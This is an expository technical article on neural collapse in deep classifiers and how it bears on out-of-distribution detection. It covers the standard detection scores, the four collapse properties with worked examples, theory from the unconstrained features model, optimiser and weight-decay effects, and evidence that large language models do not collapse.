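# Neural collapse and the detection of novel inputs

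## Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the four properties of neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the last layers of a neural-network classifier when training continues well after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. The network maps all the training images of one class to almost the same internal vector, and the vectors for different classes spread out as evenly as geometry allows. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern and measured it across seven image datasets in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

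Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input does not come from the kind of data a network was trained on. Neural collapse matters for this task because many detectors use the internal vectors that it describes. Collapse could plausibly hurt detection, because a network that maps every dog to a single point may have discarded the information that distinguishes dogs from animals outside its training set. It could also help, because inputs that land away from a few tight clusters are easy to spot. Experiments support both views, under different conditions.

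### The detection problem

An image classifier with ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck, has no output for "none of these", so it assigns even a photograph of an apple to one of the ten. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence cases it should flag for a doctor. A system that should abstain or ask for help therefore needs a separate number to indicate whether the input is familiar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate deep-learning detectors.

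Nearly every such number comes from the last two stages of the network. Everything up to the last layer turns an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, the feature (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common small image network). The last layer is linear. For each class $c$ it holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, and it computes a logit

$$z_c = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c .$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

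$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}} .$$

These probabilities add up to one for any input, even one that belongs to no class. The exponential also grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%.

### Near and far novelty

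An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region of the input space holds more than that fraction of its probability mass and a vanishing amount of the familiar distribution's mass. Loosely, this means the two distributions hardly overlap. In practice, an input to an image classifier counts as novel if its class was absent from training. A blurry photograph of a dog therefore counts as familiar for a classifier with a dog class, even if every dog photograph in training was sharp.

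Researchers usually simulate novel inputs with images from a second dataset. The most common familiar dataset in this literature is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, separated near novel inputs, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, from far ones, which also look obviously different as images. For CIFAR-10, the near inputs come from CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes) and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

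Datasets borrowed as novel inputs need some care because they can contain familiar things. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR, and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, they stopped grouping datasets by meaning and called a dataset "near" if existing detectors did badly on it, so the label depends partly on the detectors.

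### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs that seem more familiar, and accepts $x$ if the score exceeds a threshold. Papers commonly evaluate detectors with two metrics.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. If four familiar images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four novel ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are 16 pairs of one familiar and one novel image. The familiar image scores higher in all but two of them (0.4 is below both 0.6 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. A score with no information gets 50%.

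FPR95 is the percentage of novel inputs that pass a threshold set just low enough for 95% of familiar inputs to pass. For example, if 950 of 1,000 familiar test images and 300 of 1,000 novel images pass, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and random scores would give about 95%.

One detection score can be better than another on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores on a CIFAR-10 network, with texture images as the novel inputs. The newer score had a better FPR95 than the older one (52.79% versus 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% versus 88.50%). FPR95 depends on the least familiar-looking 5% of familiar inputs, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

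FPR figures are also not always comparable across papers, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Liu and colleagues use the convention above. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positive class, so their FPR is the share of *familiar* inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of novel ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### Four standard scores

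**Maximum softmax probability**, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the probability of the predicted class and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Although confidence on noise was 91%, real digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for digits against that noise was 90%. The score can therefore help rank inputs by novelty even when its absolute value is misleading. It is less useful when the novel inputs are close to the training data. For a network that tags parts of speech in Wall Street Journal text, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 80% against tweets and only 61% against blog posts, whose style is closer to newswire.

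**Energy** uses the same logits without the normalisation. Up to a temperature setting, which is usually 1, the score is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c} .$$

Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. The score is close to the largest logit and, unlike the softmax, depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, inputs with logits (12, 4, 4) and (8, 0, 0) have identical softmax probabilities, with 0.9993 for the first class, because subtracting 4 from every logit doesn't change the softmax. Their energy scores are 12.0 and 8.0. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six novel datasets, energy lowered FPR95 on their CIFAR-10 network from 51.04% to 33.01%, while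 AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that inputs with lower energy have higher probability density, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. I would not rely heavily on this argument.

The training loss depends only on the differences between an input's logits, so a network could raise all of one input's logits by the same amount without changing the loss, but this would change the input's energy. Whether energy tracks familiarity in a given network therefore has to be tested.

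**Mahalanobis distance** leaves the logits behind and works on features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature $\mu_c$ of each class from the training set, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread of training features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that spread:

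$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c) .$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to distance in directions where familiar features vary little. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a feature two units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 along the first and 16 along the second. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel inputs, Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 89.88% with the softmax baseline to 93.92% with this distance. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers raised it to 99.14%.

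**Gaussian feature density** goes one step further and fits a separate covariance $\Sigma_c$ to each class. The score is the density of the resulting mixture at the input's feature,

$$S_{\text{dens}}(x) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(h(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, recommend it partly because softmax scores mix up two things. A handwritten digit with two plausible readings gets a low softmax confidence although it is perfectly familiar, while a novel input may get a high one. On a CIFAR-10 network their density score reached an AUROC of 97.86% against house numbers and 91.34% against CIFAR-100, where the entropy of the softmax probabilities got 94.44% and 89.39%. The comparison is not purely between scores, since they also constrained the network during training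 so that distances between inputs would survive into the features. Without such a constraint, they warn, a network may map novel inputs onto the features of familiar ones. This is feature collapse, and despite the name it is a different thing from neural collapse, which concerns training examples.

None of these scores performs best in every setting. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) evaluates three of them on the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, with the following average AUROCs over near and far novel datasets.

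| Familiar data | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 90.11% | 88.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.71% | 80.26% | 66.85% |
| ImageNet (mean of three networks) | 80.75% | 73.61% | 80.24% |

The Mahalanobis score, which was so strong against house numbers in 2018, is the weakest of the three on both CIFAR datasets here. This comparison uses a different network, six novel datasets instead of one, and only the last-layer features. A score's result on one pair of datasets is little evidence of how it will do on another.

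### The four properties

Neural collapse describes where training features end up, so it needs notation for their averages and their spread. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean feature of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all training examples. Papyan and colleagues split the total covariance of the features into two parts:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

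$\Sigma_W$ is the spread of examples around their own class mean, the same matrix that the Mahalanobis score inverts. $\Sigma_B$ is the spread of the class means around the global mean.

NC1, variability collapse, is the statement that $\Sigma_W \to 0$ as training proceeds. Taken alone that is a poor thing to measure, because a network could shrink $\Sigma_W$ just by shrinking all its features. Researchers therefore report

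$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ represents noise and $\Sigma_B$ represents signal. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{+}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions where it is not zero. $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse, because the $C$ centred class means span at most $C-1$ directions and the feature space normally has more. Multiplying by $\Sigma_B^{+}$ divides the noise in each of those directions by the signal there, the trace adds up the ratios, and dividing by $C$ keeps the result from growing just because there are more classes.

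For example, two classes on a line with means at $+1$ and $-1$ have $\Sigma_B = 1$. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, then $\Sigma_W = 0.25$ and the metric is 0.25/2 = 0.125. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the metric falls to 0.005. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies both matrices by 100, so the metric does not change.

A low NC1 value shows that features are tight in the class subspace, the space that the class means span, but not how much they vary in the residual subspace outside it. This limitation matters for detection. For example, if we add a second coordinate in which both classes vary widely around the same mean, the metric is still 0.125, because the class means do not differ there and the pseudo-inverse is zero in that direction.

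NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. After subtracting the global mean, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches the same value:

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c \neq c').$$

This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With three classes, it consists of three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, such as $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The cosine of the angle between any two is $-\tfrac12$, which is $-1/(3-1)$. With four classes, the arrows point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

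To derive the general value, take $C$ vectors of length one whose pairwise cosines all equal $t$. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)t$, which cannot be negative, so $t$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. Vectors that sum to zero, as centred class means do when classes are of equal size, reach this bound, so no equal-angle arrangement spreads them further apart. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees, and for a thousand classes the means are almost at right angles. The frame also needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. Kim and Yoon point out that ViT-B, an image transformer with 768-dimensional features, cannot form a complete frame for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

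NC3, self-duality, ties the last layer to this geometry. If $W$ is the matrix of classifier weights and $\dot M$ the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, then

$$\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{\dot M}{\|\dot M\|_F} \to 0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a common scale, each class's weight vector becomes its centred class mean.

NC4 says that the network's decision approaches a much simpler rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean:

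$$\arg\max_c \big(\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c\big) \;\to\; \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\| .$$

NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 when the biases cancel the global mean. With $w_c = \alpha(\mu_c-\mu_G)$, the largest logit then belongs to the class with the largest $\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\ h-\mu_G\rangle$. Expanding $\|h-\mu_c\|^2$ gives a term that is the same for all classes, a term $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2$ that NC2 makes equal across classes, and minus twice that inner product. So the class with the largest logit also has the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for a linear classifier trained on fixed features, NC1 and NC2 together imply NC3 and NC4.

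In this limit every training image also gets the same maximum softmax probability, because every class has the same position relative to the others. Whether a novel input scores lower depends entirely on where its feature lies.

### What Papyan, Han and Donoho observed

The evidence in the 2020 paper comes from 480 trained networks. Papyan and colleagues used seven datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet) and three families of convolutional image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), choosing the depth to suit each dataset. They balanced the classes, used no data augmentation, and minimised the standard cross-entropy loss with stochastic gradient descent for 350 epochs (passes through the training data), or 300 on ImageNet. For each dataset and network, they tried 25 learning rates (10 on ImageNet) and kept the model with the lowest test error at the last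 epoch.

Most of those epochs came after the network already classified nearly all of its training images correctly. This stretch is called the terminal phase of training, and it starts when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The thresholds are below 100% because several of the datasets contain wrong labels, which can keep a network from reaching perfect accuracy. The loss is still above zero at that point, so gradient descent keeps changing the features.

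At intervals during training they passed the training images through each network and computed the quantities above. Across the 21 pairings the lengths of the class means became more nearly equal, the cosines approached $-1/(C-1)$, the distance between weights and class means shrank, and the NC1 metric kept falling well into the terminal phase. For NC4 they used test images, and the share on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed tended to zero. These are trends towards a limit, and Kim and Yoon note that perfect collapse is rare in practice, though its geometry appears before training has fully converged.

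Papyan and colleagues present the terminal phase as beneficial. Test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than at the first epoch with zero training error in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. The gains are small, and they are favoured by the selection rule, which kept the models that did best at the last epoch. Papyan and colleagues also found that, as training went on, fooling the networks took larger adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to flip a prediction).

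The networks were not very accurate by later standards, probably because they were trained without data augmentation. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 91.19%, while Mukhoti and colleagues reported roughly 96% for an ordinary softmax network a year later. A detection experiment on a modern network may therefore use features that differ from those measured in 2020.

All of these measurements used images from the seven datasets or slightly perturbed copies of them. The four properties describe where the features of familiar inputs lie and do not constrain those of inputs from unknown classes. To cover such inputs, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) later proposed a fifth property, NC5, in *NECO*. Under NC5, the mean feature of novel inputs becomes orthogonal to the class means.

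## Why training collapses features, and how far the collapse reaches

Papyan and colleagues found that the features of each class shrink towards a point during training, although the training loss contains no term for how widely they spread. A network could classify every training image correctly even if each class filled a large region of feature space. The shrinkage is caused by the shape of the loss combined with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that most training recipes add to the loss.

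### Why spread within a class is costly

In a two-class problem, an image whose correct logit exceeds the wrong one by a margin $m$ has a cross-entropy loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Two training images of the same class with margins of 1 and 3 have losses of 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both had a margin of 2, the average would be 0.127. The loss is convex in the margin, so raising the lower margin reduces the loss more than lowering the higher one by the same amount increases it. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved more generally, in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, that replacing every output in a class with the class's average output never raises the cross-entropy loss.

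The step from outputs to features is short. The last layer is linear, so moving every feature of a class to the class mean $\mu_c$ also moves every logit to its class average, and the loss does not rise. Weight decay on the earlier layers indirectly limits how long the features can get, so suppose that the objective penalises their squared length. For the $n$ features of class $c$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_{i,c}\|^2 = \|\mu_c\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2 .$$

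Moving each class's features to their mean removes the last term. Spread within a class therefore adds to the penalty and never lowers the loss, so at the minimum each class occupies a single point (NC1). The argument relies only on the loss being convex, so it also holds for squared error.

The simplex arrangement minimizes cross-entropy when the length of the output vector is limited. Without a limit, cross-entropy has no minimum, because once every training image is classified correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the loss. E and Wojtowytsch therefore restrict the outputs to a ball of radius $R$. Adding the same number to every logit would use up length without changing the softmax, so the best outputs sum to zero. With $C$ classes, the best output for a class has $R\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$ in its own logit and $-R/\sqrt{C(C-1)}$ in each of the others. With three classes and $R=1$, these values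 are 0.816, −0.408 and −0.408, and the three output vectors are the corners of an equilateral triangle.

### The unconstrained features model

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, a simplification that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. It discards the layers that compute the features and treats the features of the training examples as free variables, which the optimiser adjusts directly along with the last layer. Kothapalli (2022) explains in the review *Neural Collapse* that this is justified because a sufficiently expressive network could produce any features its last layer might need.

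Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the version closest to ordinary training. With $H$ the matrix of all $Cn$ training features and $y_c$ the label of class $c$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Wh_{i,c}+b,\ y_c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 .$$

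Their main theorem assumes that all classes have the same number of examples and that the feature dimension $p$ is at least $C$. Every global minimum then satisfies

$$h_{i,c} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H\, n}}\; w_c \quad \text{for every example } i,$$

the weight vectors $w_c$ form a simplex ETF, and all the biases are equal. The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, which is NC1, and the features are parallel to the weights, which is NC3.

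Zhu and colleagues also examined the rest of the loss surface, because a minimum can exist and still be hard to find. If $p$ is larger than $C$, there are no other local minima, and at every other point with zero gradient the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start therefore almost surely ends at a collapsed solution.

Squared error gives similar results, with a few differences described in Tirer and Bruna's *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022). With an unpenalised bias, the class features form a simplex ETF. Without a bias, they are mutually orthogonal and form a simplex ETF only after their mean is subtracted. The effect of the penalties depends on $c = C\sqrt{n\lambda_H\lambda_W}$, where $C$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of examples per class, and $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_W$ are the penalties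 on the features and weights. For ten classes of 5,000 examples each and both penalties at 0.0005, $c$ is 0.35, and the bias-free model outputs 0.65 for the correct class instead of the target 1. With both penalties at 0.0015, $c$ exceeds 1, and all weights and features are zero at the minimum. Without penalties there are infinitely many minima, most of them not collapsed, and gradient descent typically ends at one that is not collapsed. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) shows that the penalised squared-error problem also has no bad local minima.

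### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out both the input and the network. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Sufficiently wide networks still reached zero training error, and their features still collapsed. Images of a dog and a truck that were both labeled "frog" ended up at nearly the same point. Features can therefore collapse on the training set even when images with the same label don't resemble each other.

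Some networks are too limited for the model to apply. E and Wojtowytsch give an example with three points on a line, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another. A shallow network's outputs at the three points cannot vary independently, and gradient descent generally does not give the outer two the same output. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality claim to complete ResNets and transformers, which partly closes this gap.

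A result about the minimum of the training loss still concerns only training examples, because each column of $H$ represents a training image. Two networks could produce the same collapsed $H$ while one maps a photograph of an apple exactly onto the truck mean and the other maps it far from every class mean. Both would satisfy the theorem, but only the second would make the apple easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 with three optimisers, and all three networks collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy.

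### Training images collapse, test images do not

The theorem does not cover inputs outside the training set, even familiar ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished training collapse from two kinds of test collapse. Under strong test collapse, every new image from the training distribution would land on the point of its correct class. Under weak test collapse, it would land on one of the $C$ points, possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require this for a training set of any size, once training has run long enough.

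Strong test collapse is practically impossible, because the features of a network trained on ten images would then be enough to classify images as well as possible. Weak test collapse is conceivable, but the network would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points. Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, until the training loss was near zero, and measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means. Training features collapsed in most settings, though noticeable variation remained in some, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Test features did not collapse in any setting.

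When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread of test features fell but the spread of training features rose. The rise may partly reflect unfinished training, because they stopped each run at the same small loss. They expect the training spread to reach zero eventually at every training set size.

Because of the gap, familiar test images lie further from the class means than the training images did. A detector that estimates the normal spread from training features, as the Mahalanobis score does, will underestimate the spread of familiar test images. A threshold chosen on training features would also reject more than the intended 5% of familiar inputs, so the threshold needs to be chosen on held-out data.

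Later theory softens the contrast but does not remove it. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between the within-class variance on the training set and in the whole population, and the bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples per class. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) responds more directly to Hui and colleagues by proving that gradient training on well-separated classes gives both approximate NC1 and a small test error. A small test error is a weaker property than test collapse, since an image can be on the correct side of every boundary and still be far from its class mean. Both results are consistent with the finding that more data tightens the test features and with the failure of test collapse at ordinary dataset sizes.

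Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapsed features are useful for a new task. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate objects from animals on CIFAR-10 images, saved it at several points during training, and then fine-tuned each saved copy to distinguish eight of the original classes. Copies with more training collapse reached lower accuracy, as did those of a small network trained on handwritten digits. Collapse can lower accuracy by removing the differences between classes within each group. If all objects had identical features and all animals had another set of identical features, no classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy on ten classes, five in each group. But the saved copies also differ in how long they trained, so the experiment does not isolate collapse as the cause. It is also an unusually severe test of collapsed features, because training on two coarse labels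 does not require the network to keep the distinctions it needs later.

### Earlier layers collapse less

If the last hidden layer collapses, earlier layers may collapse too. E and Wojtowytsch's results on shallow networks suggest that they must to some extent, since a network can give the same output for every input in a class only if the features two layers earlier are already suitably arranged. Tirer and Bruna added a layer of weights and a nonlinearity to the unconstrained features model, and the deepest features still collapse at the extended model's minimum.

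There are few direct measurements of how far collapse reaches into earlier layers. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1,000 handwritten digits and tracked the spread at each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They call this pattern cascading collapse and present it as preliminary, because it comes from one small network and the spread in earlier layers may settle above zero. Work on the tunnel effect, a related compression in the later layers of deep networks, is better discussed with the methods that deliberately collapse some layers and not others.

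### What strengthens or weakens collapse

**Weight decay and the optimiser.** Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 small image networks with different optimisers, learning rates, momentum and weight decay. Collapse was weak without weight decay and generally grew stronger as weight decay increased, until the network no longer trained. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, strengthened the effect. Two runs that differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9) reached almost the same training loss but had considerably different collapse metrics. Zhao and colleagues do not rule out that a network without weight decay would collapse after unlimited training.

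Collapse also depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. Coupled weight decay, used in Adam, adds the penalty to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it. Decoupled weight decay, used in AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step. The results below compare the two optimisers on a ResNet-9 trained on images of clothing, both with the same training settings and using each optimiser's best run, the one with the lowest NC3.

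| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1, common settings | NC3, common settings | NC1, best run | NC3, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

In its best run, AdamW has as low an NC1 as any optimiser, but its classifier weights do not line up with the class means. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that AdamW does not produce neural collapse.

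Their explanation is based on the sum of the weight vectors over all classes, which must be zero if NC2 and NC3 hold. The cross-entropy gradients of the weight vectors add up to zero, so under SGD only weight decay acts on the sum, and it shrinks the sum to zero. Adaptive optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient. In the extreme case where only the sign is kept, one class's weight moves up by a step while the other $C-1$ move down by the same step, so the sum drifts away from zero. Coupled decay can eventually flip those signs, but decoupled decay cannot. The proof covers only this extreme case, with the features fixed in a collapsed arrangement. The explanation also shows why Zhu and colleagues found collapse to be "algorithm independent" in 2021, because they tested SGD, Adam and a second-order method but not AdamW.

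**The loss and label smoothing.** Cross-entropy and squared error both favour collapse. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value and spreads the remainder over all classes. The loss stays convex, so the averaging argument still applies. Smoothing also gives each image a finite best output. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by $\ln 91$, about 4.5. A larger gap increases the loss, so smoothing should draw the outputs of a class together even without weight decay. This is a prediction from the form of the loss, and it applies more directly to outputs than to features.

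**Classes and dimensions.** Image classifiers often have more feature dimensions than the $C-1$ that a simplex ETF needs. ResNets commonly use 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 2,048 for ImageNet's thousand. Zhu and colleagues reduced the feature dimension to $C$ on ten-class problems and still found collapse, with similar accuracy. When there are many more classes than dimensions, the features of each class can still shrink to a point, but the class means cannot all be equally far apart.

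Collapse is much weaker on hard datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in Papyan and colleagues' 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues had also made ImageNet easier than usual by using only 600 images per class and no augmentation. Strong augmentation, which shows the network altered copies of each image, makes full collapse harder to reach because the network must remove the added variation.

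Networks trained for a standard length of time, rather than for as long as those of 2020, may not collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and in BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of steps. Hui and colleagues add that training on huge web datasets often stops before one full pass through the data, so the models never fit their training set in the way that collapse requires. A detector that relies on collapse therefore needs a check that the network has collapsed. Feature normalisation can strengthen collapse when ordinary training leaves it weak.

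### Large language models

Language models are the clearest example of large classifiers that do not collapse. A model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier with one class per token, and its vocabulary is usually much larger than its feature dimension. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped the features of 14 pretrained models by the token that came next. The models were from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Variation among contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the total feature variance in 13 models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Differences between broad categories of token made up only 4–12% in those 13 models and 28% in GPT-2 XL. The shares did not change consistently with model size.

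Abrahao argues that this variance is useful information and that more training would not remove it. After "the capital of France is" and "we spent the summer in", the next word may be "Paris" both times, but the plausible alternatives differ, so the model needs different features to give the right probabilities. He proves a lower limit on the spread for categories of two tokens and leaves the general case as a conjecture. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps of pretraining, fell to 5–7% by the middle, and then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. This is a single-author preprint, but these shares are far below those of a collapsed classifier.

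Abrahao also corrects a common way of measuring NC2, which he used in an earlier version of his own work. If $C$ vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is always $-1/(C-1)$. Four arrows pointing north, south, east and west have two pairs with a cosine of −1 and four pairs with a cosine of 0, which average $-1/3$, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. Establishing a simplex therefore requires showing that the individual cosines are all close to this value, as Papyan and colleagues did for image classifiers.

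## What information collapse removes

Suppose that an image classifier collapses completely, so that every dog photograph has the same feature, whether or not it was in the training set. The feature then depends only on the image's class, and no computation on it can recover the breed, the background or the camera. This is the main reason to expect neural collapse to hide novelty. A detector has to determine whether an image resembles the training images, and collapse removes the details it would compare.

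Information theory gives the size of the loss. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the average number of bits that a feature $Z$ provides about the input $X$. With ten equally common classes, a fully collapsed feature provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, exactly as much as the label does. The information bottleneck principle, due to Naftali Tishby and colleagues, treats this as an ideal. It looks for the representation that minimises

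$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets how much the label matters relative to compression. With a large $\beta$, the best representation keeps what predicts the label and drops everything else. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* connects the two ideas with a theorem. It bounds a feature's superfluous information, meaning what it holds about the input beyond the label, by the within-class variance over the whole population.

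### When the loss is exact

The argument needs a correction for real networks, because they are deterministic and their features never coincide exactly. If the features of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images all differ, however slightly, each feature identifies its image and provides $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. This number doesn't change if the features of each class move a thousand times closer together. It drops to 3.3 bits only when the features within each class coincide.

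In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) state that for a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between input and feature is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs are discrete, it is the same constant for all but a negligible set of weights. Earlier researchers had reported that this information falls during training, but they had binned the activations before estimating it. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate measures how tightly inputs of the same class cluster.

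A binning estimate depends on bin width. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates this with a feature space of four clusters. If the bins are wider than the gaps within a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimate is close to the information in the label. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, the estimate is close to zero. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats such estimates as describing geometry, not information.

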